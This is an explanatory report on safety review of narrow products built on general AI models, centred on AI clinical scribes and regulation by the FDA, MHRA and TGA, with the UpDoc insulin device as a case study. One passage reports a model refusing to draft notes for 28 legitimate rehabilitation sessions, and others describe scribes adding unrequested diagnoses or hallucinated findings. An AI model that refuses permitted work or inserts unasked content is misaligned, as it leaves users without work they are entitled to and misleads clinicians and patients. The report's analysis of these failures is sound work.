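# Narrow Products Built on General AI Models: What Safety Reviews Check and What They Miss

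## How a general model becomes a product with one stated task

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks, such as summarising a conversation, answering a medical question and writing a computer program. US device regulators call it a foundation model. Many products that companies sell for a single task run on such a model. For example, the same model may run software that writes clinical notes for a hospital, software that sorts patients by urgency for a telephone service, and a tool that completes code for a bank's programmers.

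Such a product usually involves two companies. The model developer trains the general-purpose model and supplies it to others. The product maker builds a product on the model and sells it under its own name; device law calls this company the manufacturer or the sponsor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described this split in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Firms that build applications usually do not develop the models themselves, and they may adapt one model for many uses, only some of which make the product a medical device. Developers generally do not intend the model itself for use as a device, so any medical purpose comes from the product maker.

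### From the microphone to the draft note

A scribe, also called a digital scribe or ambient voice technology, is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. For example, a doctor in a hospital clinic might leave a phone recording on the desk while a woman describes her symptoms. She says that her knee has hurt for three weeks and that she takes ibuprofen for it, and she mentions in passing that her mother had diabetes.

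A speech-recognition model turns the recording into text and marks who said what. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design as this model paired with a language model, and traces how mistakes pass between the two. If the software credits the patient's words to the doctor, a complaint turns into a clinical finding. If it mishears a word, the note may carry the wrong drug or dose. The language model works mainly from the transcript, so it has little else to check a misheard word against. The product maker chooses the speech-recognition model, the hospital decides which phones and network the staff use, and the doctor decides when to press record.

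Next, the product maker's software adds instructions, known as a prompt, to the transcript. They specify that the language model should write a clinical note, which layout to use, and what to leave out. Much of the product can consist of this text. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), four general models drafted notes from the same standing message followed by the transcript, with no worked examples. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, developers made a scribe for medication histories from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by writing instructions and refining them on ten training videos. They used a further prompt to have the model compare its draft with the video and correct the errors.

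Some product makers also train models. The scribe company Abridge trains models on its own data and uses general-purpose models for other features, according to the company's account in *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI’s GPT-5.5* (Asawa, Sanders and Gupta, 2026). Whether or not they train models, product makers write the prompts, set any filters on inputs and outputs, and decide which model to call.

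A product's maker does not control how a given model will respond to instructions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* reports a trial of another system's prompt, written for primary-care visits, on 45 rehabilitation sessions. One of the models, Qwen3-235B, declined to write notes for 28 of them on the basis that the transcripts were not valid clinical encounters. Nobody had instructed it to reject physiotherapy sessions. The refusals resulted from combining one company's model with a prompt someone else had written.

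The product's software then sends the wrapped transcript over the internet to computers that run the general-purpose model, and receives the draft note back, through an API, a programming interface that lets one company's software call another's. OpenAI (2026) announced that thousands of organisations, including the scribe makers Abridge and Ambience, had set up its API for use under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The model developer controls this step. It chose the training data and methods, and it decides which versions to offer and for how long.

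A model developed by another company may influence when a product refuses, what content it allows, how it formats its output, and which version is running. This list is the FDA's, as summarised by the law firm Hall Render in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The product maker may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

The draft appears on the doctor's screen. She reads it, corrects it and puts it into the patient's record. The hospital controls the record system and has already decided which scribe to buy and which features to switch on. The doctor controls the final wording, at least in principle. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing about Indian outpatient clinics where a consultation lasts about two minutes, point out that clinicians short of time can easily miss errors in a note.

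*Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe that 198 emergency physicians in Alberta, Canada, used for 22,148 sessions over eight months. The steps were nearly the same. WhisperX transcribed the speech, OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the note, and the physician edited the draft and pasted it into the record. Here, though, the health service built the product itself and kept both models inside its own secure systems. The open-source version of the software lets an institution swap either model for another.

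Vaid and colleagues contrast this with commercial scribes, whose buyers, they write, cannot audit the model's behaviour. They built the alternative to these products, so they have a stake in the comparison. But even Alberta did not train GPT-4o. Running a model on its own premises lets an organisation decide where the data go and when the version changes, but it does not change the developer's training choices.

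### What the product inherits

A label such as "for clinical documentation" limits what the product maker promises but doesn't change the model, which can still suggest a diagnosis or write a computer program and still has the same faults. According to OpenAI's announcement, one family of models, GPT-5.2, powers both the drafting of clinical documents and a screen that ranks possible diagnoses by likelihood. Abridge tested one newer model, GPT-5.5, for both writing notes and answering doctors' medical questions.

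The Abridge test also found that GPT-5.5 declined out-of-scope requests more consistently than earlier models had under hostile and drawn-out questioning. This is a company's account of its partner's product, published on the day of the launch. If it is right, the product stays within its scope partly because of a new version of another company's model. Makers can also use instructions, filters or further training to keep a model on its task, with varying success.

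One kind of unwanted output is out-of-scope output, which is anything the product produces outside its stated use, whether or not the user asked for it. Suppose the note on the knee patient ends by proposing a blood test for diabetes, which nobody in the room had suggested. The proposal may be good medicine, but it is out of scope because the maker sold a tool for writing down what people said.

A hallucination is output that reads as plausible but is false or has no basis in the input. If the note records that the patient denied any knee injury, but the doctor never asked about injuries, the model has hallucinated. Notes are full of such denials, so the line fits the scribe's task and is easy to overlook.

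A single error can be both a false statement and a change in what the product does. The FDA's 2024 paper gives the example of a product meant to summarise a visit that hallucinates a diagnosis never discussed. The product has then moved from recording to diagnosing. Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, notes in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that scribes increasingly rely on general-purpose language models, and that a generative product may perform outside its purpose "with or without explicit user prompting".

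### Device approval, procurement and sector rules

Device approval starts from the stated use, which is what the maker says the product is for. A product whose stated use is medical, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, is a medical device, and software can be one. The legal terms differ slightly between countries, which matters when a product can do more than its label says. In Britain the "intended purpose" is the use given in the maker's labelling, instructions and promotional material. The American "intended use" is the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling, and the FDA may infer it from what they say, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances of its distribution. The FDA therefore has at least some room to consider the product itself as well as the maker's claims.

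Riskier devices must pass premarket review, in which a regulator or certifier checks a product before anyone may sell it. The most common American route for AI products is 510(k) clearance. The FDA's page on *510(k) Premarket Notification* defines it as a submission showing that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (the predicate), meaning that it is as safe and effective. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate takes the De Novo route, and a high-risk one needs full premarket approval.

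The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k), according to the Research Service. As of June 2026, none appeared to use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The maker of a generative device would therefore seem to have no generative predicate, and would have to base its case on an older device that works differently or use a route other than 510(k).

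Buyers can check a product through procurement. A hospital or a government sets criteria, asks for documents, sometimes tests the product, and can refuse to buy it. Ontario did all of this for AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), found that the province's evaluators had seen inaccuracies in the notes of most of the vendors it approved. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reported that scribes from 45 percent of the 20 evaluated vendors hallucinated, but cautioned that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Will Falk, a consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the results were old and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the note. He is right about the age of the results, but relying on that review moves the burden of catching errors to the clinician,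 who knows less about the model than anyone else in the chain.

Sector regulation applies to the organisation that uses the tool, or to the activity, and affects the product only indirectly. A bank is accountable to its supervisor for its lending decisions whatever software it used to make them, and a police force is accountable for its reports. Privacy law applies to hospitals in much the same way. Such rules may apply to AI without mentioning it, or may have been written for software so different that they have little effect.

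### Where a product can slip through

A product can fall outside every review, and the imaginary scribe may well do so. The British guidance treats software that only summarises a consultation for the doctor to check as administrative, not as a medical device. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act removed software for the administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a device, and the FDA's 2024 paper counts help with clinical documentation as administrative. If the hospital then buys the scribe on the basis of a demonstration, nobody outside the company has examined it.

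The boundary is not firm either. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it described as neither guidance nor a change of policy. The law firm Covington noted in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper does not settle whether a particular generative function would count as a device.

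A review may cover only a product's stated use. Suppose the maker adds a feature that suggests causes of knee pain, and the feature passes premarket review on evidence about knees. The underlying model will still answer questions about diabetes, but unless someone thought to test those answers, the file contains no evidence on how good they are. The approach under discussion at the FDA would examine the device as the maker configures and deploys it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to a passage of the paper quoted by RAPS, a body for regulatory professionals. How much of the model's other behaviour this would catch depends on how widely the testers probe.

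The model may change after a product passes review. According to the Congressional Research Service, American device regulation evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Hall Render lists the model, prompts, filters and user interface among the things that may change after release. The product maker controls most of these, but the developer of a hosted model decides when to release a new version. The FDA has long said, and its 2024 paper repeats, that a device maker using bought-in software "generally gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for the device's safety. A maker can ask for advance approval of planned changes in a change control plan, though it is hard to plan for an update that another company has yet to design.

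Some of these gaps are more urgent now than others. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In the United States, narrow reviews and later model changes are therefore mostly a problem for future approvals, but hospitals already use AI scribes that no device regulator has reviewed.

### Four views of what to review

Some people think reviewers should judge the finished product for its stated use. Others think reviewers should judge it by what it does, regardless of its label. Some would also have them review the underlying model. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a model master file, a confidential filing about a model that its developer would give the agency and product makers could refer to. Others would test the product's competence as examiners test a clinician's, with a structured assessment followed by confirmation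 in practice. People can hold more than one of these views, and the FDA's paper combines an examination of the finished device, a voluntary filing on the model and a test of competence.

Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence could answer. Does labeling a product for one narrow task keep the model to that task? Do tests of the product find faults that come from the model? Does an approval still hold after the model changes? Do buyers check the model where regulators do not? Outside medicine, do sector rules cover coding aids, software that drafts police reports, and the tools banks use?

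## The view that the finished product should be reviewed for its stated use

Supporters of this view want reviewers to take a product as it is sold and check that it safely does what its maker says it is for. They see reason to examine the underlying model only where it affects that use. Device law in the United States and Britain already leans towards this view.

### Why start from the use

The main argument is that harm depends on use. Suppose one language model writes a clinic's appointment reminders and also tells patients how much insulin to take. If it gets a number wrong in a reminder, someone arrives at the wrong time, but the same mistake in an insulin dose could put a patient in hospital. Someone who examined only the model couldn't tell how serious its mistakes with numbers would be. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 treats risk similarly. According to RAPS, the agency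 would place each software function on two axes, one for how far it acts by itself and one for how severe the consequences could be. A model couldn't be placed on either axis until someone built it into a product.

General-purpose models also have more abilities than anyone can test. A tester could spend a year on a model's chemistry and tax advice and still not know whether it records a blood glucose reading correctly. A stated use gives the tester a place to begin, but the testing is still not easy. In a passage that RAPS quotes, the FDA says the range of inputs and outputs for finished generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A label alone doesn't narrow that range, so the maker also has to design the product to accept fewer kinds of input and produce fewer kinds of output.

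Rules about a technology tend to go out of date faster than rules about a task. For example, an obscure American regulation covers the "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", a device that calculates values from empirical equations. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by regulatory consultants, describes its text as sparse. The FDA now also uses the regulation for software that calculates drug doses and software that supports decisions in treating burns. In December 2025 the agency applied it to a diabetes product that, according to its maker, uses language models to talk to patients. A rule that listed the software techniques of its day would probably not have covered these products.

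Reviewing the finished product also keeps responsibility with one company. The model master file that the FDA has suggested would not change this. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a filing would not authorise the model for any device use. The product maker would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective.

### The American principle

The FDA regulates software functions only if they meet the legal definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service. Software does not become a device merely because it includes AI, according to Hall Render's summary of the agency's position. The FDA can therefore regulate one product and not another that uses similar technology. In 2024, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to analyse users' data and give them wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive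 that the feature needed no premarket submission.

When a generative product is a device, the FDA's August paper suggests evaluating the finished device as users will encounter it, not just the model "or other isolated subcomponent", according to RAPS. This would affect product makers as well as model developers, because testing only the safest part of a product would not be enough. The agency would evaluate devices using competence tests inspired by those for clinicians. These ideas are still under discussion, and the FDA has expressly left open whether its existing legal powers would allow them.

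### Nine British scribes

Britain has gone beyond general principles for one type of product, scribes. In guidance published on 29 July 2026, the MHRA classifies nine imaginary products as devices or non-devices.

| Example | What the product does, or what its maker claims | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes the consultation | No |
| 2 | Summarises the consultation for the clinician to check | No |
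| 3 | Arranges information from the consultation into problem lists, medication lists and similar forms | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| 5 | Drafts a discharge summary or letter, drawing on the patient's record as well | No |
| 6 | Summarises, and offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| 7 | Summarises exactly as in Example 2, but the maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
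| 8 | Saves transcripts without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and recommends diagnoses | Yes |

The first five products rearrange what people said or what is already in the record. Their makers don't intend them to add anything that could sway a clinical decision. In Example 4, if the doctor says "osteoarthritis", the software may offer the code for osteoarthritis. But if she mentions only stiffness in the morning and pain on the stairs, and the software offers the same code, it has inferred a diagnosis, which the example doesn't allow.

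The MHRA's Examples 2 and 7 illustrate the stated-use approach most clearly, because the two scribes they describe have identical functions. The maker in Example 7 advertises that its product "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", and that claim alone makes the product a medical device.

Only one maker has to comply with device law, although both scribes would mishear the same words and invent the same details. One reasonable justification is that claims change how people use a product. A doctor who has read that the summary guides diagnosis will probably rely on it more, so the same error does more harm. A regulator can also hold a company to what it wrote in a brochure. But the MHRA offers no evidence that doctors read the two summaries differently, and a doctor with two minutes per patient might rely just as heavily on the one with modest advertising.

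The maker's claim may also determine whether anyone outside the company checks the product. In Britain, a device in Class IIa or above needs a certificate from an approved body, but a Class I device does not. Devices that allow "direct diagnosis" fall into Class IIa or higher, and under the MHRA's guidance a product can count as one of these just because its maker claims that it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks. On that wording, one sentence in a brochure could mean that the scribe in Example 7 needs outside certification.

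In Example 6, the product's maker makes conflicting statements. The maker labels or promotes the product as a summarising tool, with disclaimers that it gives no clinical suggestions. But the doctor can use the interface to request "insights", which may include diagnoses or treatments, and the maker discusses this feature in its sales material. The product also displays a warning that the feature "is not intended to replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment". The MHRA still counts the product as a device. A general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not help if the maker states or implies a medical purpose elsewhere, whether on a website, in a sales presentation or in an advertisement.

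The MHRA takes the stated use to cover much more than the label. It considers the product's "intended and actual functionality", and asks makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation. A maker therefore can't evade review by building and advertising a diagnostic feature and then disowning it in small print.

In Example 8, the software takes over decisions from the clinician. It saves its transcript to the patient's record without review, uses the consultation to decide which follow-up tests are necessary, and orders them. The maker intends all of this, so the product is a device. A reviewer who ignored the maker's intentions and only watched the software order blood tests would reach the same conclusion.

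Example 9 is a closer case, since a clinician still reviews the suggested diagnoses. But the software gives little or no reasoning for them, so the clinician has to rely on the output instead of their own knowledge. American law makes a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress excluded some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a device, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations.

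### When a scribe strays

The nine examples deal with what makers intend. The MHRA acknowledges that a generative scribe may also do things nobody intended, but says that misuse and unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". If a scribe sold only to summarise ends its note about a woman's knee by proposing a blood test for diabetes, that one proposal doesn't make it a medical device.

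The MHRA does expect makers to prevent such output. It says they should design products to behave consistently with their stated purpose, and reduce the risks from hallucination and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Makers should change the design first, then add other protections, and only then turn to warnings, which the agency ranks as the lowest level of risk reduction. For the knee scribe, this would favour a check that deletes any test nobody mentioned over a banner telling the doctor to read carefully.

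It is less clear who would enforce this for a product like Example 2. The MHRA describes its guidance as recommendations, except where it cites legal requirements, and the guidance does not cover its approach to non-device products. It refers those adopting scribes in England to separate guidance from NHS England. The maker of an ordinary scribe therefore knows what the MHRA recommends, but no device review checks whether the product follows those recommendations.

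The guidance also does not specify how often a scribe can go beyond its stated use before the extra function counts as part of its purpose. Nobody would say that a maker sold a scribe for diagnosis if it added a diagnosis to one note in a thousand. The case would be much harder if it did so in one note in three, and the maker knew and its customers liked it. The MHRA's appeal to a reasonable user's expectations might cover that case, but someone would first have to count the diagnoses, and reviewers who begin with the maker's statements have no particular reason to do that.

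The approach also gives companies a reason to claim only modest uses for their products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the American market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies concentrating on administrative tools and on following up established guidelines. A company that limits its product to administrative work has done what the rule is meant to encourage, but there is a problem if the product does more than its description says.

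### UpDoc, a cleared device

UpDoc makes software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared the software on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The published documents are unusually useful for testing the stated-use view because they describe a product with a narrow medical task and a conversational interface.

The product has a web portal for the clinician, an app for the patient, and a cloud service that connects the two. A doctor might use the portal to choose an insulin for a man with high blood glucose. She sets a starting dose, a maximum dose, a target range and the rule for adjusting the dose, and adds instructions for when his glucose goes too low or too high. He then reports his readings, the doses he took, his meals and any symptoms to the "UpDoc Agent" by typing, chatting or speaking. The cloud service calculates his next dose from her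 settings.

The company's summary of its application, which the FDA (2025) attached to its clearance letter, lists several limits on the software. One adjustment cannot change the dose by more than 20 percent unless the doctor decides otherwise. The software can raise the dose only once every three to ten days, depending on the insulin. It can lower the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the man reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells him to seek medical attention.

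The dosing logic is deterministic, meaning that the same readings and settings always produce the same dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows this indirectly. It describes a change control plan, cleared with the device, that requires every later modification to "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic". The law firm Steptoe likewise describes a locked algorithm that sets the dose and a language model that handles the conversation.

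The predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also works out the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes under a clinician's plan. Patients enter their data into d-Nav by keypad. The company's summary lists voice and chat entry, symptom logging and the system lock among the key differences between the products. The FDA's own comparison table has only one row for differences, which lists the types of insulin each product supports.

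The FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and decided it 85 days later. Its database lists the product as "Calculator, Drug Dose", and a branch chief in the Division of Chemistry and Toxicology Devices signed the letter. UpDoc calculates drug doses, so it went to the people who review dose calculators, as one would expect in a system that classifies products by task.

The FDA's decision summary describes the company's tests under a heading for other supportive data. The sections on non-clinical performance and clinical studies are both marked "Not applicable", which can make the evidence look thin at first. The company did no clinical testing, according to its own summary.

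There, the agency reports human factors studies, which test whether people can use a product safely. The participants included clinicians who set up treatment plans and adults with type 2 diabetes who differed in their experience of technology and in how well they managed their condition. The FDA concluded that the participants could perform all the critical tasks without use-related errors that might compromise safety. Neither document gives the number of participants or an error rate. The company also submitted software documentation for a "major level of concern", because a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm. It covered the software's requirements, design, risk analysis, cybersecurity and testing across the situations in which the company expected people to use it. The agency judged the documentation partly against guidance dated May 2005.

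This evidence makes sense for the calculator. An engineer can run a deterministic formula on thousands of combinations of readings and settings and compare each dose with the right answer. A clinical trial would add little evidence about the arithmetic, and a similar product was already on the market.

Accounts of UpDoc often mention a randomised trial at Stanford that did not test the present product or the language models now in it. The trial compared usual care with insulin adjustment through a voice-based system in people with uncontrolled diabetes. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that after two months, 81 percent of patients with the system had their glucose under control, against about 25 percent with usual care. This large difference supports the general idea of adjusting insulin between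 visits, but Vakili also explained that the trial used an earlier research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time". According to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026), the founders started the company three months after the trial ended. *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, published by the UpDoc investor Oxeon, nevertheless says that the trial validated the company's platform.

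### Which model did the FDA review?

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its product, which the company called the first medical device software to use "patient-facing large language models". The announcement gives no clearance number. Innolitics was unsure that day whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one that the FDA had not yet published.

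It almost certainly referred to the December clearance. Oxeon's page accompanying an interview with Vakili describes the cleared device as insulin management for adults with type 2 diabetes, which matches the approved use in K253281. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) gives the same submission number, and McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* links the announcement to the letter of 23 December. The device report *K253281 UpDoc* lists only one submission by the company.

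Neither of the FDA's two documents mentions that the product has a language model. The agency refers to a "Conversation Service" and to "voice or text-based interactions", which could also describe older speech software. Innolitics searched the public record for the model, its version, prompts and settings, and found none of them. It did find a January 2024 news report that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but the report came out almost two years before the clearance.

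This helps explain why the Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June 2026, more than five months after the clearance, that no authorised device appeared to be generative. Anyone relying on the public documents could have reached the same conclusion. Two weeks later, the company announced that it had an authorised generative device.

The disagreement continued after the announcement. In September, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US health department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. But the definition in the FDA's August paper, as RAPS quotes it, covers models that generate text or audio, which would seem to include a language model that talks to patients. The public record doesn't explain the discrepancy. The agency may call a device generative only if the generative part makes the medical decision, and may see UpDoc's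 conversation as a way of entering data. The version it cleared in December may also have depended less on language models than the one the company described in June, or the spokesperson may have overlooked the product.

The announcement also describes a wider product than the clearance does. In the company's example, the platform detects that a patient's glucose is drifting, adjusts the insulin, triggers a follow-up test and documents everything in the health record. The company also mentions "facilitating lab orders" and coordinating with care teams. The outputs in the FDA's documents are insulin doses, instructions to contact a clinician or seek care, advice to eat something sweet or check blood sugar, and logs of the patient's data. Some of the additional functions may not need clearance, but a reviewer who judges the product for its stated use still has to decide whether to go by the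 announcement or the clearance.

### How well the view holds up

UpDoc's design supports this view. Its maker took a narrow medical task and left the dose decision to a formula that reviewers can check. The language model cannot change the dose, however much it knows about diabetes. No one had to test its knowledge of unrelated subjects, such as tax law, to establish this.

The model can still influence the dose through the facts it passes on. Innolitics says the main risk is whether the model will "extract and route the right facts". If the man says his glucose was 80 and the agent records 180, the calculator may raise his insulin based on the wrong reading. If he says he felt a bit shaky before lunch and the agent fails to log a symptom, the system doesn't lock. The default limit of 20 percent reduces the harm from one such mistake, and he can check his recorded readings in the app. The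 rate of these mistakes depends partly on the model, and the public documents give no figure for it.

The FDA's reviewers may well have seen test results that were not made public. The published documents only summarise a confidential submission, which may name the models and their versions and report how accurately the agent recorded what patients said. The lack of published tests is therefore only weak evidence that none were run. epocrates makes a similar point about a census of AI devices in the FDA's database, which could not count validation that manufacturers had run but never disclosed. The human factors studies also had patients use the product itself, so they probably gave the reviewers some evidence about how the conversation and the calculator work together.

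The FDA could judge the finished product for its stated use and still publish the name and version of the model inside it. A supporter of stated-use review could say that only the reviewers need this information, but hospitals also have to decide whether to use the product, and they may learn things that the reviewers did not know in December 2025. If researchers found next year that a certain version of GPT-4 often confuses doses with glucose readings, nobody outside UpDoc and the FDA could tell from the public record whether the finding applied to this device.

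UpDoc is also an easy case, because its maker could separate the model from the medical decision. Digital Health Insights reports that the Nixon Law Group sees the clearance as a possible "regulatory blueprint for clinical AI", with the conversation kept separate from the clinical engine. Innolitics recommends a similar separation to companies that want the 510(k) route, and expects that products for open-ended diagnosis or for choosing treatments might need more clinical evidence or another route. A scribe can't be divided this way, because the language model's text is the product, and any sentence it writes can end up in a patient's record.

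## The view that a product should be judged by what it does

Supporters of this view want reviewers to start from what a product does in use. They would review a scribe that suggests diagnoses as diagnostic software, even if the company markets it as a documentation tool. Scribes are a good test of this view because a new kind of sentence in the note can amount to a new function.

### The argument against relying on the label

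The argument has four premises:

1. Whether a regulator reviews a product depends on its stated use.
2. The maker writes the stated use.
3. Review costs time and money, so a maker gains by describing its product modestly.
4. A modest description does not make a wrong output less harmful.

If all four are true, a company can choose whether a regulator reviews its product, and a company with a weak product gains the most by avoiding review. Supporters conclude that what the product does should determine whether it is reviewed.

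A product's stated use does affect how it is reviewed. The British guidance on scribes treats two products with identical functions differently when only one maker claims that its product guides diagnosis.

Regulators have a good reply to the point about who writes the label: they read much more than the label. The FDA may infer a product's use from its design, and the MHRA considers its actual functionality. Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), considers advertising, websites and technical documentation, as well as how a reasonable user would use the product given its design. Under its guidance, a scribe that makes clinical recommendations is a device.

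Under the Australian rule, either a medical claim or a medical feature is enough to make a scribe a medical device. As in Britain, a maker's claims can bring a product under regulation, but a disclaimer can't exempt it.

In principle, then, the two views are fairly close, but they differ on who examines the product and when. A maker decides first whether its own product is a device, and if it decides wrongly, the regulator may not hear of the product for years. Doctors are poorly equipped to catch the mistake. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on scribes available in Britain, notes that clinicians lack support for verifying a product's regulatory status.

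The evidence that makers choose modest descriptions to avoid review is only suggestive. Rebecca Bateson, a senior policy adviser at the TGA, told a conference that many scribes are not on the Australian register of approved products because their makers say they only transcribe or summarise. According to The Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?*, she added that companies advertise scribes for clinical settings and not as a "discussion summary device, and there's a reason for that". But she also said that software makers think of themselves as engineers, not manufacturers. Some may not know that device law applies to them.

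Review may also be less of a burden than the argument assumes. Emma Hossack, who heads Australia's Medical Software Industry Association, said in The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* that scribes would not suddenly be put in the highest risk class and that registration is "not especially onerous". She represents the companies that would have to register, so one might expect her to complain if the burden were heavy. It makes little difference to patients whether a company dodged the rules or never thought about them, so the argument could do without its third premise.

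Supporters of stated-use review can best challenge the premise about harm by arguing that doctors rely less on a product when its maker promises less. An anecdote from Bateson suggests otherwise. A scribe user told her about checking the notes very thoroughly on the first day, and then said "it was so good that I stopped reviewing it thoroughly". One remark is weak evidence, but this user's trust came from the product's performance, and more modest marketing would probably not have changed it.

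### The Australian review of scribes

The TGA has tried to find out what scribes on the market do. Its form for suppliers, *Digital Scribes*, broadly defines a scribe as any healthcare software that converts clinical conversations or dictation into written form. The review followed a wider examination of Australia's rules for medical software. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, published by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), reports that the earlier examination found clinicians using scribes in ways that made the scribes medical devices, while developers maintained that their products were only for summarising notes.

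The TGA published its results in October 2026. It had sent a voluntary survey to the roughly 100 suppliers it identified, and 40 responded, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). It then focused on the 12 most widely used products, from companies including Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft. Eight had functions likely to make them medical devices. The agency needed more information about two others and thought the remaining two were unlikely to be devices.

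Under the TGA's guidance, a scribe is likely to be a device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, if it triages or monitors patients, or if it generates clinical conclusions. The guidance applies this test function by function, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated parts. Some of its distinctions are:

| Function | Administrative | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
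| Referral letter | Passes on what the practitioner said or recorded | Adds suggestions about diagnosis or treatment |
| Summary of a patient's record | Organises the record without judging its clinical significance | Selects or interprets information to generate suggestions |
| Reference information | Displays it without applying it to a patient | Applies it to one patient's circumstances to generate suggestions |
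| Chatbot | Helps the user find or manage information | Generates clinical conclusions that the practitioner had not reached |

This distinction is hard to apply to summaries. Bateson told the conference that a good way to think about the definition is to ask whether software is "replacing a clinical function". A questioner later pointed out that scribes perform a clinical function too when they decide what is important enough to write down. The TGA's guidance mostly avoids this difficulty by regulating the selection of information only when it leads to a suggestion. But the letter-writing tool it gives as an example of unregulated software must not determine what is relevant in the patient's record.

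Suppose a doctor uses software to draft a letter referring a woman with a painful knee to a surgeon. Her record covers twenty years, and a letter containing all of it would be useless. If the software leaves out a blood clot from 2011, it has treated the clot as irrelevant to the operation, although it has suggested nothing. Under a strict reading of the rules, selecting information this way would make many tools that draft letters from records medical devices. Under a looser reading, software could make a dangerous omission without performing a regulated function.

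#### Features that arrive later

Many of the products began as aids to transcription and paperwork, and their makers added other functions later. The TGA found that some suppliers "may not have previously considered" the requirements for devices, as Information Age reported. This fits gradual drift at least as well as evasion. A company might begin with a transcript, add a summary, and then add a button for "insights" because customers asked for it, without feeling at any step that it was becoming a medical device company.

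The TGA therefore requires developers to reassess their product whenever they change it. If an update adds a therapeutic function, the developer must stop supplying the product until it is on the register, remove the function, or show that it qualifies for an exemption. The agency also asks health professionals to check whether updates have changed a product's purpose, which seems difficult for a doctor whose software updates automatically overnight.

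#### How much the figures show

The TGA picked the 12 products for their popularity, not at random, so the share of devices among all scribes may differ from the eight out of 12 in the sample. Popular scribes may have more features than small ones, and they may also come from companies with better legal advice. The size of the market is also uncertain, since Bateson had earlier spoken of 200 scribes. The sample is a better guide to what patients encounter, because the most widely used products presumably account for a large part of the consultations recorded. "Likely to meet the definition" is also a provisional judgement, and a supplier could still dispute it.

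The TGA's review probably contains more information about AI scribes' features than about their unintended behaviour. Medical Forum's *Is there a need for regulation of AI scribes* reported during the review that the TGA was looking at public information and materials from developers. Such material will show that a product has a button that offers possible diagnoses, but it is much less likely to show that a product meant only to summarise adds an unrequested diagnosis to one note in 300. Finding that error would require running the product on many consultations and comparing the notes with the recordings.

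Even so, the findings count against the reply that regulators already look at function. Australia's rules covered functionality before the review began, yet widely used products with device-like functions still reached clinics. The TGA discovered this by investigating, a year or more after the products came into use.

#### From education to enforcement

Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA division responsible for product quality, announced the move to enforcement in August 2026, about two months before the results came out. She said the agency, after 12 months of discussions, was "moving into compliance" for organisations that had deployed a scribe operating as a medical device without seeking approval. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) quotes her as listing "scope creep", AI that influences clinicians' decisions, and poor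 monitoring of products after release as concerns.

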